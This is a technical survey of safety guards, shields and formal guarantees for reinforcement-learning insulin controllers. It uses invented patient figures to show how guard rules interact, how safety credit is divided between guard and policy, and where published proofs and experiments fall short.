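Most systems combine these guards. At 13:00, the invented patient still has 3 units active from noon, a reading of 105 mg/dL, and glucose falling by 1 mg/dL per minute. The policy proposes 3 units. A cap of 2.5 units reduces the dose to 2.5, the IOB limit of 5 reduces it to 2, and the predictive rule, with its forecast of 75 mg/dL, reduces it to zero. Removing the cap or the IOB limit would not change the delivered dose, so an experiment that switched off one rule at a time could show no effect from either in this case. If the sensor then dropped out and disabled the predictive rule, only the IOB limit would keep the dose down to 2 units.

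This assumes that the suspension covers all the insulin the policy proposes, but the commercial rules stop only basal delivery. If a policy outputs one amount of insulin every five minutes, a designer can apply the suspension to the whole amount. If the policy recommends only boluses, as in the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, a basal suspension doesn't affect any of its doses.

Order matters for some combinations. Two caps give the same result either way round, because the smaller one always wins. Subtraction and scaling are different. *AIDCare* (2026), which describes a dose calculator for use under a clinician's supervision, chains its rules in one formula:

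dose = min(cap, max(0, carbohydrate dose + correction dose − IOB))

The same patient can get anything from 1 unit to 6, depending on how a programmer applies the cap and the subtraction of insulin on board (IOB). Suppose the invented patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate with glucose at 220, a target of 120 and 3 units of IOB. She needs 6 units for the meal and 2 for the correction, and subtracting IOB leaves 5. A cap of 4 units then reduces the dose to 4. If the cap came before the subtraction, the 8 units would become 4 and then 1. The Omnipod method subtracts IOB only from the correction, so she would still get the 6 units for the meal, or 4 with the cap.

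Rules also interact over time. Suppose a suspension stops the invented patient's basal insulin for two hours. In the two-compartment model with the 6-hour constant, her IOB falls from 2.6 units to about 1. Under the daytime limit of 3.3 units, the room for new insulin grows from 0.8 units to 2.4, just as her glucose begins to rebound and the policy proposes larger doses. She needs some of that room to replace the missing basal insulin. But if the policy responds to the rebound with a large correction, the limit allows more of it than it would have before the low, and that dose can cause another low.

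## How to divide measured safety between guard and policy

Someone who writes that a controller's safety comes from its guard may be making any of several claims, and each needs its own measurement.

In the simplest sense, a guard contributes to safety if patients would do worse without it. Testing this takes two runs of the same policy, one with the guard on and one with it off. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran this test on controllers for a pendulum and for docking spacecraft in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They call a policy dependent on its guard if performance drops significantly when the guard is off. One group of their docking policies succeeded in 92% of runs with the guard and 34% without it.

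Another claim, that the guard makes many of the decisions, requires measuring the intervention rate. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, average this rate over the situations that the guarded controller encounters, so it describes the policy only when paired with that guard. A related measure is the insulin withheld, the sum of proposed minus delivered doses. If the guard can also raise doses, added insulin needs a separate total, because a unit withheld at noon and a unit added at midnight would otherwise cancel out.

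Researchers may also claim that almost any policy would be safe behind their guard. They can test this by replacing the learned policy with a trivial one, such as the patient's programmed basal rate with standard meal boluses. If the trivial policy is as safe as the learned one, the learning has added nothing to safety, even if the learned doses look sensible.

### The four-arm comparison

A four-arm comparison tests a simple reference policy and the learned policy, each with and without the guard. The figures below are invented and give time below range.

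| | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 6% | 3% |
| Learned policy | 5% | 2.5% |

Time below range is 3.5 percentage points lower with the guarded learned policy than with the unguarded reference, but how that reduction is divided between guard and policy depends on which is introduced first. If the guard is added first, it lowers the reference's time below range from 6% to 3%, a reduction of 3 points, and switching to the learned policy removes only another 0.5. If the learned policy is introduced first, it removes 1 point, twice as much as before, and the guard then removes 2.5.

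The order of guard and policy matters because their effects overlap. Separately they remove 3 points and 1 point, but together they remove 3.5 rather than 4, because the learned policy would not have caused half a point of the lows that the guard prevents. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), a finance paper, describes the extreme case, in which all the credit goes to whichever of two features comes first. The same would happen with a dose cap and an IOB limit that both block the same overdose.

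The usual remedy is to average each component's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its *Shapley value*. With two components there are two orders:

guard's credit = ½ × [(6 − 3) + (5 − 2.5)] = 2.75 points

policy's credit = ½ × [(6 − 5) + (3 − 2.5)] = 0.75 points

The guard gets 79% of the 3.5 points and the policy gets 21%. According to *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), the rule that produces this split is the only one with four properties: the credits add up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, a component that changes nothing gets none, and when two outcomes are added, each component's credits for them add too. The rule divides the half-point overlap equally between guard and policy. This equal division is a fairness convention that doesn't correspond to anything in the patient's physiology, so a paper that reports the 79% should also report the four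 raw figures.

The method extends to guards with several rules, but each added rule doubles the number of combinations to simulate. With four components (a policy, a cap, an IOB limit and a predictive suspend), there are 16 combinations to simulate and 24 orders to average over.

"Learned policy, no guard" is also ambiguous. It can mean the same trained network with the guard switched off, which shows what happens if the guard fails, or a network trained to work without a guard, which shows what the guard adds to a design. The second network would probably dose more cautiously, so comparing against it would make the guard's contribution look smaller.

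### The share depends on the reference and the outcome

Only the reference policy changes in the next table. With the learned policy, time low is still 5% without the guard and 2.5% with it. These figures are also invented.

| Reference policy | Low, no guard | Low, guard | Guard's credit | Learned policy's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6% | 3% | 2.75 points (79%) | 0.75 points (21%) |
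| Cruder | 12% | 4% | 5.25 points (55%) | 4.25 points (45%) |
| Better | 4% | 2% | 2.25 points (150%) | −0.75 points (−50%) |
| Gives no insulin | 0% | 0% | 1.25 points | −3.75 points |

A crude reference more than doubles the learned policy's share of the measured safety, and the percentages stop making sense when the reference is better than the learned policy. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), a paper on loan-loss forecasts, has the same dependence on the reference because it credits each component model by switching it in against a chosen baseline. For insulin, the patient's usual pump therapy is probably the fairest reference, since it is what the learned controller would replace.

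Time below range is misleading on its own, as the last row shows. A policy that never doses causes no insulin-induced lows, so it beats everything else in the table on this measure, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who followed it would develop ketoacidosis. A guard that blocked every dose would score just as well. Time below range should therefore be read alongside time above range, the share of time over 180 mg/dL. The table below adds invented figures for time above range to the original four arms.

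| | Reference, no guard | Reference, guard | Learned, no guard | Learned, guard | Guard's credit | Policy's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | 6% | 3% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 30% | 34% | 22% | 25% | −3.5 | 8.5 |
| In range | 64% | 63% | 73% | 72.5% | −0.75 | 9.25 |

The guard accounts for most of the reduction in lows. The policy accounts for more than all of the gain in time in range, because the guard reduces it. Both rows are correct, so an author could use the same experiment to credit either the guard or the policy. A similar trade-off appeared in simulations by Kwon and colleagues, where a rule-based guard reduced lows but caused so many highs that the risk index rose.

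### What the intervention rate misses

Suppose the guard changes only one of a day's 288 decisions, blocking a 12-unit bolus for a meal that the invented patient from the last section has not eaten. The intervention rate is 0.3%, but that one dose could have killed her. On another day, the pump rounds 200 doses by 0.02 units, half up and half down. If the log records rounding as intervention, the rate is 69%, even though her total insulin matches the policy's output.

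*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) separates necessary interventions, without which a safety violation would have followed, from unnecessary ones. Its guard computes what a simple, formally verified controller would do and substitutes that action whenever the policy's action differs from it by more than a threshold (about 0.22 in the pendulum example). The intervention rate therefore measures disagreement with the simple controller, and it can be high even if the policy is safe and has found a better way to do the task.

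A policy can also appear safe by one guard's trigger rate and unsafe by another's. Kwon and colleagues report how often eight learned policies triggered each of two guards. The policy trained with an algorithm called PCPO kept glucose in range less than half the time. Of the eight, it triggered the predictive guard least often, at 17% of decisions, and the rule-based guard most often, at 31%. The rule-based guard forces a correction bolus when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and little insulin is active. The PCPO policy left patients' glucose high for long periods, which probably explains much of the 31% rate. Ranking the policies by how rarely they triggered the predictive guard would have put the worst one first.

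Those figures count triggers, and a trigger does not always change the policy's action. The predictive guard makes a flagged action less likely without ruling it out. The policy may still choose that action, or it may have been about to choose a different one anyway.

Very high rates of guard intervention are easier to interpret. In one experiment on balancing a simulated pendulum, *Learning When to Act* (2026) fixed the timing of the policy's actions and let it learn only the actions themselves. The guard fired on 80.6% of steps, and the system degenerated into a standard linear controller. At that rate, the results provide little evidence of whether the policy is good or bad.

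### Logs and replays

Even a log that includes the proposed doses is of limited help, because after the guard first intervenes, the policy is responding to a patient whose treatment the guard has changed.

Suppose the policy proposes 3 units at 13:00 and the guard blocks them. At 13:05 glucose is still high and the dose history shows no new insulin, so the policy proposes 3 units again, and then twice more. The log now shows 12 units withheld. Without the guard, the patient would have received 3 units at 13:00, and the policy, with that dose in its history, might have proposed nothing further. In that case the guard prevented only 3 units, and the log overstates its effect fourfold. The log can also understate the guard's effect. If a blocked dose would have caused a low, and the policy tends to overcorrect after lows, the log omits the second overdose that would have followed.

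In a simulator, the researcher can avoid this problem by running the same day again with the guard switched off. The same virtual patient starts at the same glucose level and eats the same meals, and the policy responds to whatever follows. The difference between the two runs is the guard's effect on that patient on that day.

The two runs must also use the same random numbers. The simulator of Kwon and colleagues draws a new meal schedule for every run, misestimates carbohydrate by about 10% and insulin by about 1%, and adds noise to the sensor. Without a fixed seed, part of the difference between the runs is due to chance. A fixed seed is not enough if the program draws a random dosing error only when it delivers a bolus. A blocked bolus then shifts every later number in the sequence, so the two runs have different sensor noise and perhaps different meals from that point on. Using separate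 random streams for meals, sensor and dosing prevents this.

Runs that end early can also mislead, because this simulator stops when glucose falls below 10 mg/dL. A run that ends in death after ten hours, with only the last half-hour below 70 mg/dL, has 5% time below range. Such runs need to be counted separately.

Hamilton and colleagues found worse problems when they tried to replicate published comparisons using the original code. Some studies had given the guarded policies easier starting conditions, or had tuned the guarded method but left the unguarded one at its default settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvement disappeared. Their own tests used ten random seeds per configuration and 100 evaluation runs per trained policy.

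Researchers cannot rerun a real patient's day without the guard, and switching it off as an experiment would be unethical. The closest substitute is a model fitted to the patient's own records. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* uses ReplayBG, which fits a physiological model to a person's recorded meals, insulin and CGM readings, then simulates the glucose that a different insulin dose would have produced over the same hours. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* replays a recorded day with the lunch bolus halved or increased by 50%, and finds that the difference in glucose almost disappears after dinner. Replaying a policy also requires feeding the simulated glucose back into it before each new dose.

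It is unclear how far such replays can be trusted. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* matched real patients with virtual twins by weight and daily insulin, gave both the same meals, exercise and control algorithm, and found no significant difference in their outcomes. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only the glucose levels that one working controller produced. An unguarded policy may push the model to very low glucose levels, where nobody has checked it against real patients.

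### Whether to judge the whole system or the policy alone

Some researchers would object that the unguarded arms are irrelevant to patients, who receive doses only after the guard has checked them, and that nobody proposes to sell a policy without its guard. A policy trained with the guard in place may propose high doses because the guard reduces them, which can be a reasonable design. Switching the guard off also exposes such a policy to glucose ranges it rarely met in training. Proofs give this view some support. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) derives a safety bound for a guarded policy without assuming anything about the policy itself. Stolz and colleagues also set their performance thresholds for the guarded policy.

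The argument for judging the policy alone is that guards fail. Stolz and colleagues observe that a guard relies on assumptions about the physical system, which can become false as the system changes. Kwon and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on runtime shields, whose forecasts may fail under disturbances the model leaves out. They turn off their own predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made it overreact. Simpler rules still apply in that range, but the policy's own proposals matter more there, where a low is closest. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests lifting the shield gradually as the policy becomes safe, which also requires measuring the policy without it.

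Part of this dispute comes down to how often the guard is out of action. Suppose policy A has 2.5% of time low with its guard and 5% without, while policy B has 2.3% with and 30% without. Judged as complete systems, B is slightly better. If the guard is down for a fraction p of the time, and each policy has its usual share of lows in either state, then

A's time low = 2.5 + 2.5p

B's time low = 2.3 + 27.7p

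A and B are equally safe when p is about 0.8%, or 11 minutes a day. If the guard needs a fresh CGM reading at every step, two or three missed readings a day are enough to make A the safer choice. If the guard is very reliable, B's bad behaviour without it hardly affects the average, but could still harm a patient during a single long outage.

This calculation assumes that the guard fails independently of the policy, but they often share a sensor. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the policy proposes too much insulin, and the guard forecasts a safe glucose level and allows the dose. None of the four arms will reveal this failure if the simulated sensor is accurate, so a separate test has to give both the policy and the guard the same wrong reading.

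## What the proofs for shields guarantee

Proofs about learned controllers usually concern a *shield*, a guard that tests candidate actions against a model or a formal specification and rejects or penalises those that fail. A proof covers every day on which its assumptions hold, not just the days a researcher chose to simulate, but for insulin most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions.

### A specification, a model and a monitor

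*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. The designer writes a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the drone never hits a building", and supplies an approximate model of the environment. An algorithm computes the shield from the specification and the model. At runtime the shield monitors every action and replaces any that could lead to a violation. The computation doesn't use the policy, so the same shield works with any policy.

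*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the computation with a delivery drone on a grid. The algorithm first marks the cells where the drone would hit a building. It then works backwards and marks as dangerous every cell from which the wind could force a crash, whatever the drone does. When it finds no more such cells, the remaining cells form the *winning region*. From each of them, at least one action keeps the drone inside the region however the wind blows, and the shield allows only such actions.

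If the proof's assumptions are true, the guarantee holds even for a policy that picks actions at random, because the shield alone ensures the guaranteed safety. The policy affects only how well the system does its task. One of the assumptions is that the model is accurate. Könighofer and colleagues point out that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not prevent the system from reaching it.

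### Why insulin is a hard case

For states outside the winning region, Könighofer and colleagues suggest a predefined fallback such as braking or landing. A pump's closest equivalent is to stop delivering insulin, but the insulin already under the skin keeps lowering blood glucose.

A safe state therefore has to be defined on glucose and active insulin together. Take the invented patient from the earlier sections, whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, and count only *excess* insulin, beyond what her basal needs and her food will use up. At 110 mg/dL with no excess insulin, she is safe. At 110 with 1 unit of excess insulin, she is on her way to 60, and nothing the pump does can prevent it. With a floor of 70 mg/dL, the winning region is every state in which

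glucose − 50 × excess insulin ≥ 70

The delay makes the backward computation long. If insulin acts for four hours and the controller chooses a dose every five minutes, a bad dose can cause a violation up to 48 steps later.

Much of the patient's state is also hidden. The simulator of Kwon and colleagues has 18 state variables, and the sensor measures only glucose. Ten possible values for each variable would give 10^18 combinations, while the methods that Könighofer and colleagues review can handle billions of states. A designer can shrink the model to a few variables, as in the inequality above, but then the proof applies only to the small model. When the true state is uncertain, a shield can still be sound if it allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations, though this makes it cautious.

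A shield cannot guarantee that glucose stays below an upper limit if the patient can eat any amount without warning. A surprise meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate raises the invented patient's glucose by 300 mg/dL, and no controller can safely give enough insulin in advance. At 120 mg/dL, the inequality allows only 1 unit of excess insulin, which covers 10 grams. If the specification requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL whatever she eats, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. The designer then has to weaken the specification or assume a limit on meals.

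### Barrier functions and verified controllers

A *control barrier function* gives a way to compute a shield for quantities that vary continuously. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. At each step the filter delivers the dose closest to the proposed one that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −c × h

where c is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system can't cross.

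The obvious choice for insulin, h = glucose − 70, does not work directly, because a dose has no immediate effect on the rate of change of glucose. In the standard simplified model of glucose and insulin, the pump changes insulin in the blood, insulin in the blood changes insulin action in the tissues, and only insulin action changes glucose. A usable barrier has to include active insulin:

h = glucose − 50 × excess insulin − 70

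When one unit of excess insulin acts, glucose falls by 50 mg/dL and the excess falls by 1 unit, so h doesn't change. Food raises h. Only a new dose lowers it, by 50 per unit, so a filter that never delivers more than h/50 units keeps h at or above zero, and therefore glucose at or above 70 mg/dL. At 200 mg/dL with 1 unit of excess insulin, h is 200 − 70 − 50 = 80, and the filter delivers at most 1.6 units. The filter is an IOB limit that rises with glucose, and this argument fully proves its guarantee.

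The proof assumes that one unit always lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. With no excess insulin at 200 mg/dL, the filter allows 2.6 units. If one unit lowers her glucose by 65 mg/dL that day, perhaps because she exercised, that dose takes her down to 31 mg/dL. A filter that assumes a drop of 65 mg/dL per unit would allow only 2 units. That dose is safe on both kinds of day, but on an ordinary day it leaves her at 100 mg/dL, 30 mg/dL above the specified minimum. A filter designed to cover a wider range of sensitivities withholds more insulin from the average patient.

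Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, object that barrier-function methods need an accurate model of each patient, which is hard to obtain and changes over time. They propose a complete controller, rather than a guard for a learned policy, and prove that it keeps glucose within a chosen range for every patient whose parameters fall within known bounds. The controller uses the glucose reading to compute the insulin action needed, then the blood insulin level that would produce it, then the pump rate. The theorem requires that the error at each stage starts within a set band, that meals raise glucose no faster than a set limit, and that the controller's settings satisfy six inequalities involving the bounds.

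One inequality applies when glucose reaches the floor. The controller has already stopped the pump by then, so the body's tendency to return to its basal glucose must outweigh the remaining insulin action. With a basal glucose of 100 mg/dL, a floor of 70 mg/dL and the paper's average parameters, this tendency raises glucose by 0.84 mg/dL per minute, so the remaining insulin action must lower it by less than that. The inequality can't hold if the patient's basal glucose is at or below the floor.

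The larger problem is that insulin acts too quickly in the model behind the theorem. Insulin from the pump enters the blood immediately, with no absorption from under the skin. With the average parameters, its action peaks about 19 minutes after a dose, while rapid-acting insulin in people peaks after one to two hours. The proof also assumes that errors in the controller's estimates never exceed three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, about 0.27% of them are larger, or roughly 0.8 a day with one estimate every five minutes. Singh and colleagues also simulate the controller on a more detailed 13-state model, but the theorem covers only the simple one.

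Other researchers have used theorem provers. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a method in which the designer writes a model in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that mix program steps with continuous change, and proves it safe. The ModelPlex tool then turns the verified model into a runtime monitor that allows only provably safe actions. This work doesn't concern insulin. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2017) does, but it applies formal methods at design time, when the settings of a PID controller have to meet requirements that include avoiding low glucose. The safety result would not carry over to a learned policy that replaced that controller.

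### A shield that learns its model

Kwon and colleagues replace the hand-written model with a learned forecast. Their policy assigns a probability to each combination of discrete bolus and meal levels. The shield pairs each of the few bolus levels that are most probable under the policy with every meal level and forecasts glucose for each pair.

The forecaster is a neural ordinary differential equation. Several networks each output the rate of change of a hidden state, rather than future glucose directly, and a numerical solver adds up the small changes to trace a path forward. The forecaster combines these paths using weights fitted to the patient's recent data by least squares, so it can adapt to a new patient without retraining. Kwon and colleagues test it on forecasts up to two hours ahead.

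The shield flags a candidate if its lowest forecast glucose is under 80 mg/dL, 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. It also flags a candidate whose highest forecast exceeds an upper threshold set somewhat below 180. If it flags nothing, it leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. Two other rules use no forecast. When glucose is below 60, the shield pushes the policy to recommend rescue carbohydrate, typically 15 grams, and penalises every bolus. When glucose is between 70 and 180, it penalises all but the two lowest bolus levels.

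Because the policy can recommend food, it can recover from some states that a pump alone could not. But it still can't stop the basal insulin.

The accompanying result, Theorem 5.2, begins with a definition. A forecaster is reliable, with margin ε and failure rate α, if for any action

Pr(forecast − true glucose ≤ ε throughout the horizon) ≥ 1 − α

Only forecasts that are too high count as failures, because they can hide low glucose. The theorem guarantees that if the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, any action the shield permits keeps true glucose at 70 or above throughout the horizon, with probability at least 1 − α.

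The shield permits an action only if the lowest glucose forecast is at least 80. If the forecast is never more than 10 too high, true glucose never falls below 70. Under the proof's assumptions, the forecast is this accurate with probability at least 1 − α, so glucose stays at or above 70 with at least that probability. The reasoning is sound for a shield that blocks every action it flags, but the guarantee depends on whether the forecaster and the program match the assumptions.

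### Whether the forecast is good enough

Kwon and colleagues justify the 10 mg/dL margin as about twice the forecaster's root-mean-square error, which was 4.42 mg/dL on held-out simulated days. Errors were much larger in a separate analysis on unseen patients. For type 1 diabetes, the mean absolute error with personalised weights was 12.8 mg/dL in adults, 16.3 in adolescents and 30.0 in children.

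In all three groups, the average forecast error is larger than the margin that the theorem requires the forecast to stay within almost all the time. This requirement is also stricter than a limit on the average error, because it applies to the worst moment in the whole horizon. The theorem could still apply if nearly all the errors were underestimates, but nothing in the reported results suggests this, and the paper gives no value for α.

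Reliability also has to hold "for any action". The forecaster learned from days when one policy chose the doses, but the shield uses it to judge doses from eight policies. The forecaster has little basis for judging a dose that the original policy would never have given.

Sensor error also uses up some of the margin. In this simulator, a slow drift can make readings up to 10% too high. A forecast of 80 mg/dL that starts from such a reading may correspond to a true value of about 73, which leaves 3 mg/dL for all other errors.

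### How a bad policy weakens the guarantee

The definition of reliability does not specify what the probability averages over. Suppose it averages over every dose the shield checks, and α is 1%. A bad policy proposes 1,000 doses, of which 900 would cause a low. If the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high for 1% of those 900, up to 9 of them pass. The other 100 doses pass too. If all 9 pass, the patient receives 109 doses, and about 8% of them cause a low.

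If a better policy proposes 100 dangerous doses and 900 harmless ones, the same forecaster lets through 901 doses, of which 1 (0.1%) is dangerous. The share of dangerous doses among those the patient receives therefore depends heavily on the policy, even though the policy's quality does not appear in the theorem.

The premise could also mean that the forecaster must be 99% reliable in every state, including the rare ones. Then the guarantee would hold for every policy, as it does for the drone. But nobody can check that premise by measuring average error, and it is much less likely to be true.

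### What the program does with a flagged dose

The theorem is about permitted actions, but this shield never forbids an action. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged action's probability and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Kwon and colleagues do this to keep some probability on every alternative. They choose the penalty for each learning algorithm based on performance on validation data. The table shows how likely the policy still is to choose a flagged dose when the shield flags no others.

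| Probability before the shield | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 0.00003% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.003% |

A penalty of 15 works almost as well as a true block. But with a penalty of 5, a policy that would otherwise choose a dangerous dose 99% of the time still chooses it 40% of the time. The penalty has the least effect when the policy is most confident, and a confident policy can still be wrong about a patient unlike the one it trained on.

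A less obvious gap is that the theorem applies only to the candidate doses the shield screens, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Suppose those candidates hold 97% of the probability, the shield flags all of them, and the penalty is 10. The unscreened doses carry no penalty, so their share rises from 3% to more than 99%, even though the shield has no forecast for them. A designer could close this gap by always including a zero dose among the candidates and blocking every unscreened dose.

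The check for high glucose makes this situation common, at least as the paper states the rule. Each forecast starts at the present moment, so if glucose is already 220 mg/dL, every forecast has a peak of at least 220 and the shield flags every candidate, including the correct dose. All candidates receive the same penalty, so their ranking doesn't change. A dose with a forecast low of 50 is penalized no more than one with a forecast low of 110. The check for lows therefore has no effect on the choice between candidates when glucose is high, which is when a policy has most reason to propose a large bolus. The paper's code may handle this case differently.

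The designers switch off the forecast check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. The theorem then covers only decisions made when glucose is between 80 and somewhat under 180 mg/dL. In that range, another rule already penalises all but the two lowest bolus levels. The proof therefore covers small doses at normal glucose, but not most large ones.

In simulation, the shield still improved time in range for most of the policies. This evidence is experimental, and the theorem adds little to it.

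### One decision and one week

Even if every premise held, the guarantee would cover one decision at a time. The simulator accepts up to eight boluses a day, or 56 a week. If each has a 1% chance of failure and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a week is

1 − 0.99^56 ≈ 43%

To bring the chance of at least one failure in a week down to 1%, the failure rate per dose would have to be about 0.018%. Demonstrating a rate that low takes thousands of checked forecasts for each patient. Failures are also unlikely to be independent, because a forecaster that estimates someone's insulin sensitivity wrongly on Monday morning will probably do so again that afternoon. Clustering makes a week with at least one failure less likely, but it concentrates the lows in the patients for whom the forecaster is least accurate.

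Könighofer and colleagues show that this problem affects probabilistic shields in general. In their example, a risky action has a 10% chance of disaster, a safe action has none, and the specification allows a total risk of 10% over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the policy could always take safe actions afterwards. A policy that takes the risky action all four times has a 34% chance of disaster. A shield can keep track of the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

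A short forecast horizon causes a related problem. Under the straight-line curve with a 4-hour duration, half of a bolus is still active after two hours. If the invented patient receives 2 excess units and her forecast glucose two hours later is 85 mg/dL, the dose passes a two-hour check, but the remaining unit lowers her glucose to 35 mg/dL unless she eats. A winning region excludes that state because it contains only states from which the patient can be kept safe indefinitely. To exclude it as well, a check with a fixed horizon needs either a horizon as long as the insulin acts or a limit on the insulin still active at the end.

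### A margin from past errors

A designer can also set the margin from the forecaster's past errors, which is the idea behind *conformal prediction*. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses this method in a controller called TSODE.

In the standard method, the designer sets aside some forecasts that were not used in training, for example 99, and records how much too high each one was. For a 5% failure rate, the margin is the 95th smallest of these errors. If that error is 18 mg/dL and the floor is 80, the gate requires a forecast of at least 98. When a new error is ranked with the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th old error. This argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution, and it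 holds even if the forecaster is poor, though the margin is then wide.

The guarantee does require *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case must be as likely as any old one to appear at any place in the sequence. A new patient breaks this if insulin affects her more strongly than the people in the calibration data, because her errors then tend to be among the largest. Her actual rate could be 20% instead of the stated 5%, and the gate would not show it. Kwon and colleagues likewise criticize earlier conformal shields because their guarantees often fail to extend to changed dynamics.

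Meals can make the forecast wrong in either direction. An unannounced meal pushes glucose above the forecast, and the immediate harm is that the gate withholds insulin the patient needs. An announced meal that isn't eaten is more dangerous, because the forecast includes a rise that never comes. The calibration data also overlap. TSODE acts every three minutes on the last half-hour of data, so neighbouring cases share most of their input, and 99 errors from one afternoon contain far less information than 99 from separate days.

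### The gate in TSODE

TSODE's policy fits in a table. It sorts glucose into bins 20 mg/dL wide and the trend into seven bins. For each combination, it estimates the average reward of every bolus from 0 to 3 units in steps of 0.2. During training it uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a random value for each dose from the range of rewards consistent with the data, then picks the dose with the highest draw. This way it keeps trying doses with little data. The controller adds insulin for scheduled or predicted meals before the safety check.

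A neural differential equation then forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes. The gate tests a weighted average of the forecast values, with the earliest weighted most, and the average slope from the present reading to the end of the forecast. The dose passes if both are above their limits with the required probability. If it fails, the controller searches for the largest reduced dose that passes, and gives zero if none does.

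A high probability that the average is acceptable is a weaker guarantee than one about the minimum. For example, if the five forecast values are 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 mg/dL and each weight is half the one before, the weighted average is about 92 mg/dL, even though the forecast ends at 60. The slope test is meant to catch such cases.

The short horizon is harder to compensate for. Suppose the invented patient is steady at 150 mg/dL, has eaten nothing, and the policy proposes 3 units. Only about an eighth of the dose acts in the first half-hour, so a perfect half-hour forecast ends at about 131 mg/dL. That is above the floor of 80 plus a margin of 18, and the slope is only −0.6 mg/dL per minute. The full dose would lower her glucose by a calculated 150 mg/dL, which is lethal. Her survival then depends on the hand-built rules after the gate, which include IOB caps, a late-night cap, and limits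 based on glucose and its trend.

The search for the largest passing dose adds to the risk because it delivers doses at the edge of the test, where a small error in the forecast decides the outcome. When glucose is high and rising, Liu and colleagues bypass the gate. This lets the controller respond quickly to meals but removes the forecast check when doses are most likely to stack.

### What the TSODE experiments measured

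Liu and colleagues simulated virtual adults for 44 days each and evaluated the last 14. The table gives the averages they report.

| Controller | Time in range | Below 70 mg/dL | Mean glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed meal boluses | 15.0% | 0% | 212 mg/dL |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% | 99 mg/dL |
| Predictive control with Thompson sampling | 75.9% | 23.1% | 101 mg/dL |
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% | 124 mg/dL |

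Glucose is low for 60% less time under TSODE than under the PID controller. But it is still low 8.8% of the time, or about 127 minutes a day. That is more than twice the consensus limit of 4%, even though the paper describes the system as certifying each insulin action. The comparison also favors TSODE, because the PID controller was meant to hold glucose near 120 mg/dL but averaged 99. Better tuning alone might have removed many of its lows.

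The abstract gives a time in range of 87.9%, which matches the average of the three patients the paper lists individually. The average for the larger group is lower, at 83.8%. The results for an unseen patient, adult 005, are also unclear. The text reports 88.9% in range and 3.8% low, but the results table has 91.3% and 1.7%, and the baseline figures quoted beside them belong to adult 001.

Every simulated day had the same four meals at the same times, with 50, 70, 15 and 60 grams of carbohydrate. Days this similar nearly satisfy exchangeability, so the experiment can't show what happens when exchangeability fails. Liu and colleagues also don't report coverage, the share of forecasts whose error stayed within the margin, although it is the one number that would test the conformal guarantee directly. They also didn't run TSODE without the gate, so the lower time below range could come from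 the gate, the hand-built caps, the policy, or running glucose 25 mg/dL higher than the PID controller did.

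## The same policies with and without a guard in simulation

Kwon and colleagues tested eight learning algorithms with each of two guards and without a guard. Huang and colleagues compared a policy with a guarded version, but the guarded version also learned differently. Zhao and colleagues, in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, report results only for the guarded system.

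### Policies tested on new patients

All eight algorithms use *safe reinforcement learning*, which trains a policy to earn reward while keeping its total penalty for dangerous glucose levels under a limit. PPO-Lag, for example, multiplies the penalty by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, and it increases the weight for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. This affects what the policy learns but doesn't block any dose after training.

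Kwon and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three age groups and three kinds of diabetes: type 1, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. In type 2 diabetes, the body still makes some insulin but responds weakly to it. They trained each policy on a single virtual patient for 5 million five-minute steps, or about 48 years. They then tested it, without further training, on that patient and the nine others in the same age group for seven simulated days.

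PPO-Lag kept its training patients in range 85.3% of the time and new patients 75.2%. For six other algorithms, time in range was between 8.4 and 12.7 points lower on new patients. The eighth, PCPO, kept even its training patients in range only 37% of the time, so its score had little room to fall.

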